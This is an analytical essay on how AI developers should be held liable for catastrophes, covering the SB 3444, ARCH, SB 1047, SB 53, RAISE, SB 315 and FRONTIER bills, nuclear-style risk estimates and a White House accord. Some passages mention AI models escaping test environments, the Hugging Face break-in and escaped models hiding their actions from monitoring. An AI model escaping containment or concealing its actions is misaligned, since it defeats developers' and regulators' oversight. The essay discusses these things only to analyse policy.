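Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a fellow at Fathom, illustrates the complaint with the weedkiller Roundup in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. In 2014 a hose broke and soaked Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, with Roundup. He later learned that he had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, and sued Roundup's maker, Monsanto. The Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which fell to $21 million after appeals. Ball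 asks readers to imagine the reverse, with the agency calling Roundup dangerous and a jury declaring it safe. He thinks everyone would find that absurd, so he finds it strange to let a jury overrule the agency in the other direction.

The two situations are less alike than Ball suggests, because a regulator's approval usually sets only a minimum. The experts were also more divided than he implies. He counts the World Health Organization among the bodies that thought the chemical safe, but its cancer agency had classified it in 2015 as probably carcinogenic. Ball's argument about the punishment is stronger. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which the courts eventually cut to about $10 million. Monsanto could not have predicted either figure by reading the agency's assessments.

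The usual reply to Ball and Fathom is that courts already weigh industry practice, so jurors do not have to invent a standard. A developer can call experts to describe what its competitors were doing at the time, and jurors have a good reason to find it careful if it did as much as any of them. But this helps AI developers less than it helps doctors or builders, because AI companies keep much of their practice secret and have had little time to settle on common practices. A court may also decide that the whole industry was careless.

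Ball wants developers to have a firmer promise. In the second part of his Hyperdimensional essay, he considers a safe harbour for companies that follow the industry's best practices. A company with a better idea than those practices could ignore them and rely on its insurance. He also imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that divide liability between developers and their business customers. Such contracts would have done little for Hugging Face, because it was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. Ball accepts that his scheme does not suit catastrophes.

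### Illinois SB 3444: protection after the largest disasters

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would have given developers a safe harbour on much easier terms. Cutinello, reporting for the Daily Line, described SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's formal name, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if:

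- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- it published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model

A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have contributed to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The protection therefore applies only to the most damaging cases. If a carelessly released model seriously injured 99 people in one of these ways, they could all sue for negligence, but none of them could if it injured 100.

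The protocol would give those people little in exchange. It needs only a "high-level summary" of the tests, safeguards and risk thresholds the developer has chosen. The developer must state whether outsiders will assess the model, but can answer no. A developer could qualify by promising one week of testing and doing it. The bill requires the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a company that promised to monitor its model and stopped the day after release would keep its protection unless a court found it reckless.

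A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agency would not have to find the models safe. Read literally, the bill would treat a developer that did either as having met all the conditions of the section, including the condition that it not be reckless. A court would probably reject that reading, but the bill's loose drafting allows it.

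Fair notice is a poor justification for SB 3444. American courts already require malice or recklessness for punitive damages in most cases, so a merely careless developer faces little punishment for the bill to remove. The bill would mainly take compensation away from victims, and the notice objection is weakest against compensation. A jury that knew about the disaster would still decide whether the developer had been reckless, which is the judgment developers have most reason to fear. The bill also would not prevent Weil's punitive damages for near misses, because a near miss does too little harm to count as critical.

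The bill had few supporters. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints a report in which Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." In an article excerpted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of opposition to this particular exemption.

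In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444, and that it had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The bill's committee deadline was extended repeatedly, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### The ARCH Act: penalties without fault

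By contrast, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a template for state bills that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes that kill at least 100 people or do comparable harm. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that an AI model had acted unexpectedly.

A developer also crosses the threshold if its models together cause 100 deaths within twelve months, even in separate events. A company would reach it if courts found its chatbots responsible for nine suicides a month for a year. The rule is demanding, but it gives fair notice of who will pay compensation, because a developer knows beforehand that taking care will not excuse it.

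It is harder for a developer to know whether the act covers its model. To count as a "frontier AI model", a model must be capable of causing harm on a catastrophic scale. The developer has to estimate that capability before release, but it will be indisputable once a catastrophe has happened. Judging it in hindsight matters little if the developer only has to compensate victims, since strict liability depends on the outcome anyway.

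But the state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation. The act does not require developers to take any particular precaution, so the only violation seems to be causing a catastrophe. A company that had taken every known precaution could therefore owe a penalty on top of full compensation. The act does not specify how to count violations. A disaster that killed 100 people could cost the developer $5 million in penalties if it counts as one violation, or $500 million if each death counts separately.

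A "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure also counts as a catastrophe, and in that case even the $5 million cap does not apply. The act does not define "significant", so its largest penalties apply to its vaguest category of harm. In *BMW v. Gore*, the company could at least look up a maximum fine of $2,000. A state adopting the ARCH Act could solve these problems by reserving penalties for developers at fault and capping the penalty for each catastrophe.

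The template would take effect 90 days after enactment, though that figure is in brackets and each state could change it. It does not say whether it covers models released earlier. If a state enacted it unchanged on 1 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 April. If a model released in 2026 then caused a catastrophe in June 2027, the victims and the developer would disagree, as courts did over Superfund, about whether the law's retroactivity depends on the date of the harm or the date of the release.

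Legislators could settle this by adding a sentence to the act that requires compensation for new harm from old models but limits penalties to conduct after the start date. That limit would matter most for models that anyone can download, because the act makes their developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, and those developers cannot recall the copies.

### The dispute over SB 1047

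In 2024, California's legislature tried to write an open-ended standard into law. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An earlier version would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose such a risk. Opponents said these phrases were too vague for a technology with no settled safety practices. Supporters replied that courts had applied reasonable care for centuries and that developers already owed this duty under negligence law.

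The supporters were right about compensation, because the bill would have added little to what a careless developer already risked. The vagueness objection was stronger against the civil penalties, which could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could calculate the maximum penalty for a first violation, $20 million, but could not be sure which tests would satisfy a court.

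Under SB 1047, courts would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies developing similarly powerful models. Industry practice would therefore have been part of the statutory test, and a developer could have read its competitors' published protocols before releasing a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main reason was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, not that it was vague. A year later he signed SB 53, which contains no general duty of reasonable care.

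### Laws that let developers set their own limits

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must state the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could be dangerous, but the law does not set any. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report serious incidents within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

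New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state removed that ban from the final version, along with a requirement for outside audits.

Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. Auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical.

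The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating the risk itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and leave a safety margin. They must not release a model that fails their own criteria. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful models. The Act gives companies until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

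| Law | Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | State officials | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Outside auditors and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
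| EU AI Act and code | The developer, which must justify its choice | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the law's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, praises it for "setting clear expectations" before a catastrophe occurs. The law is fairly clear about what a developer must publish and report, but like the other two state laws, it does not specify how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

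A developer can hardly claim it had no notice of a framework it wrote itself. But careful developers may expose themselves to more punishment than careless ones. Suppose Larkmoor promises in its framework to monitor every hacking test, while a competitor promises only "appropriate safeguards". Both run a test without monitoring, and nothing goes wrong. Under SB 53, California could penalise Larkmoor for breaking its promise but would struggle to show that the competitor had broken its own, so Larkmoor's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next year.

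Minimum requirements for every framework would reduce this problem. They would also give developers better notice, because a company could read what the regulator expected instead of guessing whether a jury would later find its own framework too weak.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

Congress has considered such minimum requirements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have restricted state laws on the subject for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Large developers would have a year from enactment to comply, leaving them about six months to study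 the rules if the official met the deadline.

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act defines an acceptable level of protection. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Independent, government-licensed verifiers would apply this test to the very largest developers at least every six months.

The test is hard to apply. Weil's imaginary model would fail because its expected cost from the risk of extinction, $80 billion, exceeds its average gain of $50 billion. If the verifier put that risk at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in a million, the expected cost would fall to $8 billion and the model would pass. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count. A company's profits may be far smaller than what its customers gain, or they may come largely from competitors' losses. And the bill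 counts only a "material" risk of catastrophe, so a developer could argue that one in a million is too small to consider.

Verifiers would therefore face much the same uncertainty as Weil's juries. But they would be experts, would usually judge before anything had gone wrong, and would work from methods the government approved when it licensed them. A developer that disagreed with its verifier could object while there was still time to change the model.

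The bill also handles punishment more carefully than the ARCH Act. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day are for specific violations, such as refusing to hire a verifier or breaking the developer's own framework, and failing the benefit test is not listed among them. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and since any loss of control of a model would count, the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A company that reported such an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, a sum it could calculate in advance.

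If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict it. The written order would have to identify the model, list the restrictions and set a timetable. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A developer that has received such an order knows what it must do, so lack of fair notice is not a serious objection to punishing it for disobedience.

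Passing the verifier's assessment would not protect a developer from lawsuits. The bill gives verifiers, but not developers, immunity for catastrophes caused by models the verifiers assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. It would stop states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but would preserve generally applicable laws. A jury could therefore still decide with hindsight that a developer had been negligent, even though a licensed expert had approved its precautions. Ball and Fathom's complaint would remain, though the written assessment would be good evidence of what the developer could have known.

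By September the bill had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted to add a rule on containing models. A specific containment rule would give developers better notice than the benefit test does, because engineers can check a test environment more easily than they can estimate a model's value to society.

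### Could the law set a number?

Nuclear regulators have gone further and stated how much risk they will tolerate. In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two numerical safety goals. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people living in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

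At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal came to 5 in 10 million a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would expose every person on Earth to twice that risk. A legislature would probably want a much stricter limit for AI, since the nuclear goal covers only the few people living beside a plant, while extinction would kill everyone.

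Engineers check a nuclear plant against these goals by breaking an accident into steps. They might estimate that a certain pipe will break once in 1,000 years, that the emergency pumps will fail in 1 of 1,000 such breaks, and that the containment building will then leak in 1 case out of 10. Multiplying the three gives that accident a 1 in 10 million chance each year. They repeat this for every other accident they can think of and add the results. Many of the figures come from long records of how pumps, valves and pipes have performed.

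An AI developer could try the same method. Suppose its models leave their test environment in 1 of 1,000 tests, its monitoring misses 1 escape in 100, and 1 in 100 unnoticed escapes leads to a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10 million per test, or 1 in 1,000 a year for a company that runs 10,000 tests. But this assumes that the monitoring detects escapes as well as it detects ordinary faults. Unlike a failed pump, an escaped model may hide what it is doing. If escaped models do this and the monitoring misses half of them, the yearly risk rises to 1 in 20.

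Testing alone cannot supply the missing numbers. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in which it never happens. For less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million. The trials must also resemble real use, and nobody can safely give a model real opportunities to cause a catastrophe in order to measure how often it would.

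Before a legislature could enforce a numerical limit on AI risk, developers and regulators would need to agree on a list of the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. They would also need a shared record of failures from which to estimate the probability of each step toward one. That record is thin, and if California's allegations are true, OpenAI has not publicly disclosed most of the times it lost control of a model in testing. Someone independent would have to make the estimate before release, because a jury that knows about a disaster can misjudge whether a developer met even an exact limit.

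The nuclear commission uses its safety goals to decide which rules to write, then penalises operators that break those rules. It does not fine a plant merely because the plant's estimated risk exceeds the goals. AI regulators could likewise use a rough estimate of the chance of extinction to decide, for example, when a hacking test needs a second monitoring system. A developer would then have to install the second system, and nobody would have to prove the chance of extinction in court.

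### Promises to the White House

While Congress debated its bills, the federal government relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with them to regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. The accord contained four commitments without deadlines. In December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

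| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety team of its own to watch over its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

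The accord's promises are voluntary. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so the accord, like SB 53, does not define acceptable risk. A company that hires an auditor on 30 December will meet the deadline even if the auditor does no work until June, and the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish.

The promises do not give the companies notice of punishment. Meta would not break any law merely by failing to hire an auditor by 31 December. The vice president's remarks would strengthen Meta's objection to a later fine, because the government had told companies that it preferred cooperation to regulation.

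The promises could still matter under existing laws. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might be liable for deceiving the public, and it could not claim that it lacked notice that deception is illegal. In a negligence case, victims could point to the companies' new standards as evidence of what careful developers do. If five of the six companies monitored every hacking test by February 2027 and the sixth did not, victims could cite the other five's practice against it. But the standards will give notice to other developers only if the companies publish them, and they would be poor evidence of what OpenAI should have done in July 2026.

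Courts should also be wary of treating a company's promise as proof that it already had a duty to do what it promised. Otherwise, the six companies that signed would risk more than competitors that had promised nothing, and fewer companies would sign the next accord. A statute could avoid this by turning the promises into requirements for every large developer from a stated date. If Congress passed such a statute in March 2027 and it took effect that September, the law could fairly punish any large developer that had no outside auditor that September, even one that had never signed the accord, but it could not fairly fine a signatory for missing the deadline of 31 December 2026.
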